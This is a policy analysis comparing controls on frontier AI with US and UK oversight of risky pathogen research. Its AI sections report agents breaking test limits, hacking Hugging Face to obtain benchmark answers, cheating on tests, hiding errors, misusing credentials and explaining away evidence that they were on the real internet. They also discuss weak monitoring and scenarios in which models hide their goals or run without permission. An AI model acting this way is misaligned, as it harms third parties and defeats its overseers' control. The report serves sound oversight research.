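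Anthropic also decided in early April that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences were improving. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced thieves, and that staff were running more autonomous AI agents than existing monitoring could handle. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It also reduced the number of accounts with access to model weights and blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default.

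Withholding a model could make theft more or less likely. Thieves have more reason to steal a model if they can't buy access to it, but a withheld model may need copies on fewer computers, which leaves fewer to protect.

### The Hugging Face breach

The AI agent that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 turned out to be many agents from OpenAI, which was testing how well several of its models could hack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, that the company had never intended to release. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part and copied some private test data to a public page.

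| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet, which the test rules did not allow |
| 4 to 8 July | Heavy activity by agents crashed an internal service, and OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing |
| 8 July | Agents again found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet |
| 10 to 13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
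| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | A security alert led OpenAI to discover what its agents had been doing |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible |

The intrusion lasted about four and a half days, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The agents took a limited amount of private data and gained wide control over several groups of servers. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI reported no effect on customer data or its products.

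Hugging Face contained the attack and reported it to the police before OpenAI knew it was responsible. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI found out. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some login details that OpenAI had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident.

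The agents attacked Hugging Face to find answers to a hacking test, though no person had told them to attack it. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Most agents had already obtained the answer by cheating but wrongly believed that the marking system required more, so the break-in did not raise their scores. A few agents refused to join in, and one wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical".

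People at OpenAI did not act on early warnings. The leaders who dealt with the crash in July did not know what another team had seen in May. OpenAI had also switched off safeguards it uses in public products, because the test was meant to measure the models' full ability. It had not extended its monitoring of the models' written reasoning to these tests.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying the incident. Monitoring may also work less well on later models. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI found that the written reasoning of its next model, Astra, revealed substantially less about possible misbehaviour.

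OpenAI isolated the research model's weights, paused part of the training of models it intended to release, and moved staff to safety and security work. Its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold at the end of August. Staff must now pause any activity that triggers one of the most serious alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

### Three more break-ins and a series of disclosures

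OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had entered real systems, at three organisations in all. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they had it because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing company.

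In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as a fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of data. Each time, it recognised that the company was real but carried on. Claude Mythos 5 put malicious software online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it, including one at a security company. The model's reasoning had acknowledged that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. An internal test model broke into a third organisation and stopped once it realised the target was unrelated to the test.

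The earliest of these three incidents dated from April, so it went unnoticed for about three months. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed anything. US Representative Casar complained in a follow-up letter that Anthropic had not fully answered whether there were others.

At first Anthropic attributed the incidents more to the test arrangements than to the models' values. A month later it also blamed the models for explaining away evidence that the internet was real, and for being willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. Six runs out of 141,006 is only about one in 23,500, but developers run so many tests that even a rare failure will happen several times.

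Outside testers reported similar problems. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that it had deliberately given Mythos 5 access to the live internet and that the model had taken unauthorised actions there. On the same day OpenAI (2026) reported that two of its testing partners had seen its models exceed the limits of their tests.

OpenAI then began publishing cases under a new reporting system. The first six, in September, involved unreleased models that hid errors, misused login details or moved files online during training and testing, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*. Four more, in October, involved financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of the new cases critical but discovered and disclosed them only months after they happened, according to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue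 AI incidents* (2026).

Another case became public only because outside researchers, led by the Nightingale Collective, found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted it had not disclosed the episode. The company said AI developers had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*.

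There are therefore probably more cases than the known ones. The known cases are also a poor way to compare companies, because a company that searches its records and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that does neither. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 13 cases involving Mythos Preview and seven involving Opus 4.7. All of them come from Anthropic's own reports, and the difference between the two models could reflect how closely staff looked at each.

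### What a limit on public access could have prevented

| Incident | Status of the model | Could a limit on public access have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Mainly an internal model, with some activity by GPT-5.6 Sol | No, OpenAI was running the tests |
| Opus 4.7 enters a company's systems | Public | No, it happened in a test without the public safeguards |
| Mythos 5 puts malicious software online | Trusted access | No, it happened in a test |
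| Anthropic's test model enters an organisation's systems | Internal | No, the public had no access |
| Mythos 5 acts without permission in a UK test | Trusted access | No, the tester was a government institute |
| OpenAI's six September cases | Unreleased | No, they arose in training and testing |
| Outsiders reach Mythos Preview through a vendor | Trusted access | No, a limit was already in force |

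Only the vendor case in the table involved unauthorised people. Their access reportedly began on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the model, according to VPNCentral's *Unauthorized users reportedly accessed Anthropic’s restricted Mythos cyber model through vendor environment*. In the other cases, people allowed to run the model lost control of what it did. Limits on who may use a model cannot prevent that, just as the select agent rules could not stop approved laboratories from sending out live anthrax by mistake.

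In several of these incidents, the public version would have been safer. When OpenAI later ran the hacking test with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, its models were over 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding systems. Anthropic says the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked what its three models did. Both claims come from the developers and concern models that misbehave on their own. A person determined to misuse a model may still get around the same safeguards.

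The incidents are weak evidence against withholding models, however, because OpenAI and Anthropic would have run most of these tests whatever they planned to release. Withholding adds risk when it leaves staff working longer with a model that lacks the safeguards a public release would have required. It may also add risk by denying access to outsiders who would have noticed a fault, but nobody has measured either effect.

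### The argument against delaying release alone

*Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from the forecasting group AI Futures, argues that withholding could still be harmful because of what the withheld model does in the meantime. Its reasoning has five steps:

1. A developer uses a new model internally before releasing it, and increasingly relies on it to help build the next one.
2. The model that does this work may shape its successor's goals. If it has goals that nobody intended, or serves only a few people, its successor may do the same.
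3. A check before release may come too late to stop a successor that is able to take control from people. The successor might hide its goals or outmanoeuvre its overseers, competition might push the company to release it anyway, or a thief might release it.
4. While the public has only weaker models, outsiders cannot see what is coming or prepare for it.
5. Meanwhile the strongest models, and the power they bring, belong to a few people.

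The essay tentatively concludes that a developer should not delay public release unless it also slows development and internal use. It even suggests that it would be better for companies to release models close to automating AI research before using them for that research.

The first step has already partly happened. Claude writes a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic adds to its main software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

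There is less evidence that a model passes on its goals, but Anthropic has shown how flawed training can produce bad goals. Its researchers trained a model on 80 exercises in which it was possible to cheat. In simulations, the model then broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tried to get round safety monitoring. It had behaved less badly before this training. People had made the mistakes that allowed cheating in those exercises, but a model that helps to write exercises for its successors could make similar mistakes, by accident or on purpose.

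Nobody can test the third step yet, because it concerns models far more capable than today's. If the step is wrong, a developer could catch a dangerous successor before release, and the case for changing internal use first would be much weaker.

The fourth step is right that outsiders depend on what companies tell them. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that after the July breach, Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety. But public release reveals only part of the danger. Opus 4.7 was publicly available, but outsiders learned of its break-in only when Anthropic searched its own records. They would have learned more from timely reports about internal tests. The essay's counterargument is that limiting access to selected researchers and officials loses most of the benefit,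 because wide use shows what a model can do and makes more people aware of it.

On the fifth step, companies that withhold models already help choose which defenders get the best tools. This influence is much weaker than the threat to democracy that Stix and colleagues describe, and it would become such a threat only if a company's lead grew much larger.

### Replies to the argument

The most immediate objection is that public release makes misuse easier. The essay accepts this for the near term but judges the risk of catastrophe from models like Mythos to be low, and argues that Mythos should have been released soon after its training. This position is easier to defend for hacking than for biology, where defences take longer to build. However, the essay notes that refusing dangerous biology questions hinders fewer defenders than refusing hacking questions does. A public model that reliably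 refused dangerous biology questions would give outsiders most of the benefits the essay argues for.

Public release also helps rivals. The essay calls this plausibly the biggest disadvantage of release, because it would bring dangerous models sooner and shrink the leading company's head start, leaving it less time to make its next model safe. It is still uncertain how much withholding models slows rivals. Anthropic has begun trying to block the use of its public models for advanced AI research, which could reduce the problem without delaying release.

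A delay in release could also be a first step towards slowing development. According to the essay, this is very possible, and people who have that aim should admit it, at least to themselves. OpenAI's conduct in August gives the idea some support. The company slowed the release of Astra because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities, then paused some model work, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports. But the Hugging Face breach had just given OpenAI a separate reason to pause. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, then developed a stronger model that it used internally.

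### A stronger model with no planned release

Anthropic disclosed a model it called "Model 2" in a 186-page risk report on 14 August. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of the exploratory versions it routinely trains and does not intend to release. Staff used Model 2 and Mythos 5 heavily for coding, data generation and work by AI agents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising*.

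The size of Model 2's lead depends on the measure. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that it led by only 1.5 points on an index of general ability, roughly a month's progress. On a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, had scored 54.8%, so the result may be only a rough guide. If it is roughly right, the gap between internal and public models was widest in AI research, where the essay considers it most dangerous.

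Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", partly because of the summer's incidents. It was also less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in its assessments of earlier models, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. METR had already questioned an earlier risk report, from February, in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. It wrote that, on that report's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low.

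The August report lists eight ways in which a misaligned model might cause a catastrophe. They include weakening safety research, corrupting the training data of later models, and continuing to run inside the company without permission. All three would begin with internal use. Anthropic argues that the risk is low, partly because its monitoring would reveal a model with such aims. As thezvi points out, that monitoring had missed real break-ins until OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search. A model that deliberately hid its actions would be harder to catch than the models in those break-ins, which mostly thought they were doing their assigned task.

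The report covers events only up to 15 July, so its latest information was a month old when it came out. By then, people outside Anthropic could judge its strongest model only from the company's description.

### The debate over keeping models internal

By November the gap had apparently grown. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources who said that both companies had models far more powerful than any they had released, and that these models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some of the models could already do very valuable work, and an Anthropic mathematician had used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years.

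Many employees no longer thought the companies could safely release such models. One proposal was to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Some employees wanted to stop training new models entirely, while others thought researchers could still solve the problem. Because the sources were anonymous, it is hard to tell how many colleagues agreed with them. But the companies' own incident reports support the worry about control.

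An Anthropic spokesperson replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company said its responsibility began in training and covered its own use of models. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

Restricting a model to internal use would still protect the public from criminals who would otherwise have used it, at least until a rival released something similar. This would do least to reduce the danger that most worried the employees, because a model that staff cannot control in a test is already inside the company. A company that could not sell access to its best model would also have more reason to use it for research, including developing its successor.

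In one option Mills describes, companies would keep their strongest models private but sell products based on them, for example in science and mathematics. The public would get some of the benefits, and customers would have less opportunity to misuse the model. But the company would run the model on much more work than it does in tests, so it would need the monitoring that was missing in July.

Stopping or slowing training takes effect before there are weights to steal or agents to control. Anthropic said it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model so it could increase security.

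## Overseeing the institutions that do dangerous biology

A government can act before a dangerous experiment begins, much as an AI developer can delay a training run. US officials have tried to do this since 2014, mostly by refusing to fund the work. The H5N1 bird flu papers had shown that publication was a late point to intervene.

Most US rules are conditions attached to grants. No general federal law on laboratory safety carries enforceable penalties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The select agent rules are a partial exception, covering only certain pathogens and toxins. Otherwise, federal policy generally doesn't cover privately funded research.

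### The 2014 pause

In October 2014, after that summer's accidents at federal laboratories, the White House paused new federal funding for experiments that scientists expected to make certain viruses more harmful or more transmissible. The pause covered the viruses that cause influenza, SARS and MERS, a severe lung disease related to SARS. Officials also asked scientists who already had federal money for such work to stop voluntarily. NIH halted 21 projects and over the next three years exempted ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS.

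The government used the pause to study the risks and benefits of the research and to design a permanent review. In 2016 its biosecurity advisory board, the NSABB, proposed the term "gain-of-function research of concern" for the small share of experiments that might produce a pathogen able to cause a pandemic (GAO, *High Risk Research*, 2026). NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, once the new review was ready. As with the H5N1 papers, this did not depend on having a new defence in place.

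### The 2017 review of pandemic pathogens

The new system, Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO), applied to proposals to create, transfer or use an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen". This meant a pathogen that was likely to spread uncontrollably among people and likely to cause serious illness or death, and that someone had made more transmissible or more virulent.

A funding agency, usually NIH, had to recognise such a proposal and refer it to a committee at its parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS). The committee considered the risks, the benefits and the laboratory's ability to work safely. It then advised the agency, which made the final decision.

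By 2022 the committee had reviewed only three projects. In 2018 it approved two, which allowed Yoshihiro Kawaoka's and Ron Fouchier's groups to resume the kind of bird flu research that had started the debate. HHS did not announce the approvals, and the public learned of them from a news report in *Science* in February 2019.

Three projects in about five years could mean that such research is rare, but the definition was also narrow. A virus that killed a small share of those it infected might not count as virulent enough, however fast it spread. In 2022 the NSABB proposed dropping the emphasis on high fatality rates. As Zimmer and Mueller (2022) pointed out, COVID-19 had shown the problem by causing global devastation with a low fatality rate.

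The committee also never saw projects that NIH decided not to refer. One was a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York organisation that studied bat coronaviruses with the Wuhan Institute of Virology. NIH decided P3CO did not apply because nobody had shown that these viruses could infect people. As a precaution, it told EcoHealth to report immediately if an altered virus grew much faster than expected. In October 2021 NIH said EcoHealth had been slow to report that mice infected with one altered virus became sicker than those infected with the original. EcoHealth disputed this. NIH also said the viruses in the experiment were too different from the COVID-19 virus to have caused the pandemic.

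### The Boston University experiment

In October 2022 scientists at Boston University posted a paper about a hybrid of the original COVID-19 virus and the Omicron variant. They wanted to know what made Omicron milder. They infected mice from a strain that is unusually vulnerable to the virus. The original virus killed all the mice it infected, the hybrid killed 80%, and Omicron killed none.

Whether the scientists had made a virus more dangerous depended on which virus the hybrid was compared with. The university compared it with the original virus and said the experiment had made that virus less deadly. Critics compared the hybrid with Omicron, the variant then circulating, and said it was deadlier and might still evade people's immunity. Both descriptions of the mouse results were correct, but neither gave a death rate for people. AI developers face the same problem when they choose which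 earlier model to compare a new one with.

The university's safety committee and the Boston Public Health Commission had approved the experiment. But an official at the NIH institute that funded the laboratory said that the team had not described this work in its grant applications or progress reports. The university answered that it had paid for the experiment and that federal grants had only helped to develop the tools, but the paper listed federal grants among its sources of support. By the university's account, the study was among the experiments that federal review does not cover, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health.

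A direct federal grant might not have led to a P3CO review either. The scientists or NIH would first have had to decide that the hybrid was an enhancement, and then that the virus was virulent enough to qualify for review. The university had arguments against both conclusions.

Nobody reported a human infection with the hybrid virus, and *Nature* published the study in January 2023. The case is therefore weak evidence that the experiment was dangerous, but much better evidence of a gap in oversight, because a laboratory with federal grants could do disputed work on a pandemic virus without any federal official deciding whether it should. The city's approval did matter, because Boston's rules for high-security laboratories apply regardless of who funds the work.

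### The 2024 policy and the 2025 suspensions

In May 2024 the White House combined P3CO with the rules on dual-use research of concern and gave institutions a year to prepare. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that the new policy replaced a short list of pathogens with broad categories, including threats to crops and livestock. Scientists and their institutions would identify the work that needed review, and the riskiest proposals would still go to a government department. According to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), more studies would need special review than before, though fewer than under an earlier proposal.

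That October, Gillum and colleagues brought together 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers to discuss how to carry out the policy. Participants supported its aims but found the text repetitive and its main terms unclear. One said that the people responsible for applying it "literally don't know how to apply this". Others expected institutions to interpret the same rule differently. Some also feared that research would move to places the policy did not cover, though this was only a prediction.

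The policy was never really tested, because on 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days. The order also told agencies to end funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and to suspend it elsewhere. By mid-September the deadline had passed, and Britschgi (2025) reported that advocates of tighter rules feared the administration was backing away from its promise. The replacement came more than ten months late.

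The suspensions came much faster. In its *Implementation Update* of May 2025, NIH told grant holders to check their own projects for possible dangerous gain-of-function work, and it began suspending projects in June. The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on HIV and tuberculosis, counted more than 40 suspended awards, at least 22 of them on tuberculosis. In a letter to the White House, NIH flagged another 172 for possible suspension.

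Tuberculosis was an odd main target of the suspensions, because experts do not usually expect it to cause a sudden pandemic. It kills more than a million people a year, but it spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it. Some of the other suspended projects studied antibodies and did not use pathogens directly, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2025) protested on behalf of 40 organisations that the suspensions were holding back treatments and diagnostic tests.

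Under P3CO, three projects had gone to its committee in five years, and the order stopped more than 40 within months. P3CO probably missed some dangerous work, and the order clearly stopped some projects that posed little pandemic risk.

### What the July 2026 policy changed

The White House approved the new policy on 20 July 2026 and published it eight days later.

| Stage | What triggered action | Who decided | Money covered | Projects affected |
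|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 pause | Work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous | NIH and other funders | Federal | 21 halted by NIH, of which ten later resumed |
| 2017 P3CO review | Proposals involving an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen | The funding agency, on a committee's advice | HHS | Three reviewed by 2022 |
| 2024 policy | Proposals in two broad categories of risk | The funding agency, with review by its department for the riskiest work | Federal | Overtaken by the 2025 order |
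| 2025 order | Funded projects that might be dangerous gain-of-function research | NIH and other funders, under White House guidance | Federal | More than 40 suspended |
| 2026 policy | Any proposal that might have one of seven outcomes | The funding agency, on an independent board's advice | Federal, with some reporting of other work | Earlier suspensions continue until the new system is ready |

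The ban on dangerous gain-of-function research covers work that could seriously harm society and that is intended to produce one of seven outcomes, does produce one, or has a "substantial risk" of doing so. These include making a pathogen more harmful or easier to spread, helping it resist treatment or immunity, changing which species it infects, and recreating a pathogen that no longer exists. The ban also covers mirror organisms, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules.

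A rule about outcomes can cover a pathogen that nobody has thought to list, but it also requires scientists to predict what an experiment will do. Research that only "could potentially" have one of the seven outcomes counts as *potential* dangerous gain-of-function research under the policy, and an agency may fund it only after the new board has reviewed it and confirmed that it falls outside the ban. The policy sets no numerical threshold between a substantial risk, which rules out federal money, and a smaller one that needs review. A scientist who thinks an experiment has a 10% chance of making a virus spread more easily may therefore struggle to tell which applies.

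The policy also leaves some doubt about whether the ban is absolute. Its opening says the most dangerous research should not happen "in any circumstance", but a footnote tells reviewers to weigh the harm against possible medical benefits.

US agencies may not fund any life science research in a "country of concern", even harmless work that involves no dangerous pathogens. When they fund research in other foreign countries, they must check that the laboratory meets US safety standards. The policy would almost certainly have denied US money to the H5N1 experiments in both Rotterdam and Wisconsin, but it could not have stopped a Dutch funder from paying for the work in Rotterdam.

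Institutions that break the rules face much the same penalties as under November's DNA screening policy, including up to five years without federal life science grants. Institutions must also accept that their compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay them. This wording comes from the False Claims Act, a fraud law under which an institution that makes a false certification can owe three times the government's loss.

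The timetable is unclear because one part of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance and another gives them 180, so the deadline is either November 2026 or January 2027. The review board was due in October. In *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH told scientists that projects it had already paused would stay paused until it set out its own requirements. Huxiu reported that 40 projects were still suspended.

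### Supporters and critics of the new policy

The administration argues that taxpayers should not pay for research that could endanger them. In the HHS press release, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said that the policy replaced weak oversight with "clear, enforceable safeguards". In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH director Jay Bhattacharya called it the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. He has also argued that funding agencies will no longer be able to evaluate their own work.

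ASM (2026) replied that the definitions were broad and the penalties high, so the policy would end research the country needs to prepare for outbreaks. The society's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, wanted the government to invest in safer facilities and training instead, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Safer facilities would reduce accidents but would do little to stop someone from misusing a published result.

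Microbiologists have an obvious interest in keeping their funding, but some critics of the new policy have long wanted stricter rules. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Stanford University, has pressed for them since the bird flu experiments. He said agencies could apply the policy in ways that range "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University thinks the policy is meant to discourage infectious disease research generally. She also pointed out that scientists often cannot predict an experiment's result and do the experiment to find out.

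It is uncertain how much the country loses by banning this research. GAO reviewed publications from 2019 to 2024 and interviewed eight experts. It found that the research had improved knowledge of how pathogens infect people and spread, but it found no broad agreement on how far the research had led directly to vaccines or treatments. There was much wider agreement that the research could be dangerous. These findings support strict limits on the few experiments most likely to create a pandemic virus, but not the suspension of studies of antibodies or of a treatable disease.

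In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), infection prevention consultant Brenna Doran asked what specific gap another oversight committee would fill. One gap was that under P3CO, NIH could keep a project away from outside reviewers by deciding that it did not qualify. The new board is an improvement because it can look for projects that were wrongly excluded.

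### Scientists and funders as judges of their own work

Even so, the people who want to do the research make most of the first decisions. A scientist must state in writing whether a proposal falls under the policy, and the scientist's own institution must certify the answer. They know the work best, but both could lose a grant if they answer yes. Gillum and colleagues cite earlier findings that senior, high-status scientists often resist safety requirements.

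Each year, the board may randomly audit up to 25% of the proposals that scientists have declared outside the policy. At a 25% rate, a scientist who wrongly cleared one proposal a year would have a 42% chance of avoiding any audit for three years. The large penalties may still deter deliberate lies, but they do less to prevent honest mistakes about an unclear definition, and they may lead cautious scientists to drop safe projects.

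The definition has also kept changing. "Gain of function" is not a strictly scientific term and came from policy debates, according to The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate*. Gounder's *Fauci hearing fact-check* says the definition was rewritten six times in thirteen years. Some of these changes were useful, since P3CO's definition fitted COVID-19 badly. But frequent changes make it harder for institutions to train staff and for anyone to compare how much dangerous work different policies allowed.

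Funding agencies also keep considerable power under the new system. They set up the board together, and its advice does not bind them. An agency that chose a project because it thinks the science is valuable has a reason to see the risks as manageable. If outsiders can see the board's advice, it will at least put pressure on an agency that wants to ignore it.

Outsiders have seen very little of this oversight until now. GAO found that HHS told other parts of the government, but not the public, how many projects involved certain higher-risk pathogens and what it had done about the risks. In 2023 GAO asked HHS to explain who sat on its review committee and how they applied their criteria, but HHS had not done so by December 2025. The new policy requires the board to name its members and publish an annual report on its recommendations. The board can leave out details that would reveal security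 or business secrets, so it is unclear how informative the reports will be.

### Rules that apply whoever pays

The 2026 policy covers more privately funded work than P3CO did, because its yearly reporting requirement applies to all work at a federally funded institution, whoever paid for it. Boston University would therefore have had to consider whether its hybrid virus met the definition, and report it if so. But it could have reported the experiment after finishing it, and the new board would have had no role because nobody was asking for federal money. The government would also have treated the report as confidential business information where appropriate.

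A company or institute with no federal life science funding does not have to report anything. The policy "strongly" encourages it to adopt similar procedures and warns that not doing so could affect later applications for grants or contracts. This warning gives the government little leverage over a company that never intends to apply. A privately financed AI developer would be in much the same position under a similar rule.

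Other recent US measures have the same limit. The draft safety policy that NIH (2026) published in August would cover natural pathogens as well as genetically modified ones, but only at institutions that NIH supports. NTI points out that the DNA screening policy is limited in the same way.

Britain regulates laboratories rather than grants. Under regulations from 2014, anyone who genetically modifies microbes in a laboratory must assess the risk and place the work in one of four classes. The laboratory must notify the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, before starting work in any class except the lowest. For the two highest classes, it must also wait for HSE's written consent. HSE inspectors can order a laboratory to stop, and breaking the rules is a criminal offence. HSE also keeps a public register of the work laboratories have reported to it.

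British safety authorities put the COVID-19 virus in the second-highest of their four hazard groups. In Britain, the Boston experiment would probably have needed consent in advance, even though the university said it had paid for the work itself.

The British system still relies on laboratories to classify their own work first, although HSE can disagree. It also focuses more on accidents that could harm people or the environment than on whether someone might misuse a published result. Like Britain's rules, Canada's pathogen laws apply regardless of who funds the work, and they did not stop the team that rebuilt horsepox there.

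Britain also had a regulator that was too close to the work it oversaw. In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus, which infects farm animals, escaped from a licensed site at Pirbright in southern England and reached eight farms. The environment department had licensed the site and was also a major customer of the government laboratory there. An official review recommended that HSE take over as regulator, so that the body responsible for safety would not also be paying for the research.

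Creating a US regulator with similar powers over private laboratories would require an act of Congress. Bills introduced in the Senate and House in March 2025 would create an independent board that could approve or refuse high-risk research, but only when scientists seek federal funding for it.

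## Where controls on AI can act

Most US rules on dangerous biology work through federal grants, but private companies pay for nearly all frontier AI, so governments need other ways to control it. Before an AI model can contribute to harm, someone has to collect data, buy computing power, train the model, store its weights and use the model, first inside the company and perhaps later outside it. A person who wants to cause harm may also need something physical, such as DNA.

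Controls can act at each of these stages. The table shows which of three sources of harm a control at each stage can address: misuse by outsiders, misuse by insiders, and accidents, including a model acting against its developer's wishes.

| Control point | Sources of harm it reaches | Can a mistake be reversed? | Who can enforce it | What biology suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Misuse by outsiders and insiders, mainly in biology | Not once the data are public | Laboratories, databases, funders, governments | Withholding works only for results that are not yet out |
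| Computing power | All three | Partly, since a supplier can cut off a customer but cannot delete a finished model | Chip makers, cloud companies, governments | Physical supplies are easier to control while suppliers are few |
| Decision to train | All three | Yes, until someone copies the weights | The developer, or a regulator with legal powers | Review plans early, but expect surprises |
| Security of weights | Theft by outsiders or insiders, and models that copy themselves | No | The developer, or inspectors | Keep few copies in few places |
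| Internal use | Insiders and accidents | Use can stop, but harm already done remains | The developer, or a regulator that knows about the model | Approved people also cause accidents |
| Hosted access | Mainly outsiders | Yes | The developer, or a government order | Vetting works but slows research |
| Release of weights | Mainly outsiders | No | The developer, before release only | Nobody can recall a published paper |
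| Physical inputs to harm | All three, where harm needs a material | Only until delivery | Suppliers and governments | Controls fail if some suppliers ignore them |

### Training data

AI models for biology learn from records of genes, proteins and experiments. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes restricting a small part of this data before AI developers can get it.

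Their evidence comes from models whose developers left out data on viruses. ESM3, which designs proteins, did noticeably worse on virus-related tests when trained without viral proteins. The developers of Evo 2, which works with whole genomes, left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the model did poorly at predicting how well variants of human viruses would function. Some of the same researchers later trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect people. It became better at predicting the sequences of other human viruses and which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity.

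The data therefore matter, at least for predictions on a computer. But the later experiment also shows that a developer's own decision to leave data out is weak protection, because anyone who can download the model and find the data can add them back.

The proposal sorts new data into five Biosecurity Data Levels. Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and would have no restrictions. Level 1 covers general data on the genes and proteins of viruses, and providers would record who used the data. Level 2 includes data on how animal viruses move between species, and users would have to prove their identity. Level 3 covers data on traits of human viruses, such as how easily they spread, and each use would need approval. Level 4 would have the strictest controls and covers data on changes that make a potential pandemic virus more dangerous than its natural form.

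For levels 3 and 4, scientists would work in a "trusted research environment". They would send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and could take out only results that someone had checked. Health researchers in England and the United States already use patient records this way, though not to train large AI models. If a pathogen was causing a serious outbreak, officials would lift the limits on data about it.

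The experiments support restricting genetic sequences better than they support the proposal's strictest levels, which mostly cover measurements of what a virus does. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that such measurements are especially useful for training dangerous models, but they acknowledge that several models use sequences alone to predict how well a virus will function. If sequences are enough, much of the useful data is already public and therefore outside the proposal, which covers only new data.

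The proposal's enforcement plan draws on the failures of biology oversight. Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write clear rules for all scientists, whoever funds them. Scientists would get decisions by a guaranteed deadline and could appeal them, whereas the NIH committees that control access to human genetic data can take months, and their refusals are hard to challenge. Other countries would also need to adopt similar rules, because a laboratory abroad could publicly release the same kind of data.

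### Computing power and the decision to train

Training a leading model takes many specialised chips, which few companies make. A government can count and license chips much more easily than it can track files. State AI laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Only a handful of models exceed that threshold today, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

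A fixed computation threshold will miss a growing number of dangerous models, even as it covers more models overall. If better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given ability every nine months, as they once did in image recognition, an ability that needs 10^26 calculations now would need a quarter as many in 18 months. Specialised biological models can also be far smaller than general ones. The threshold is therefore a poor measure of danger, though it is a reasonable way to identify the companies building the most advanced models.

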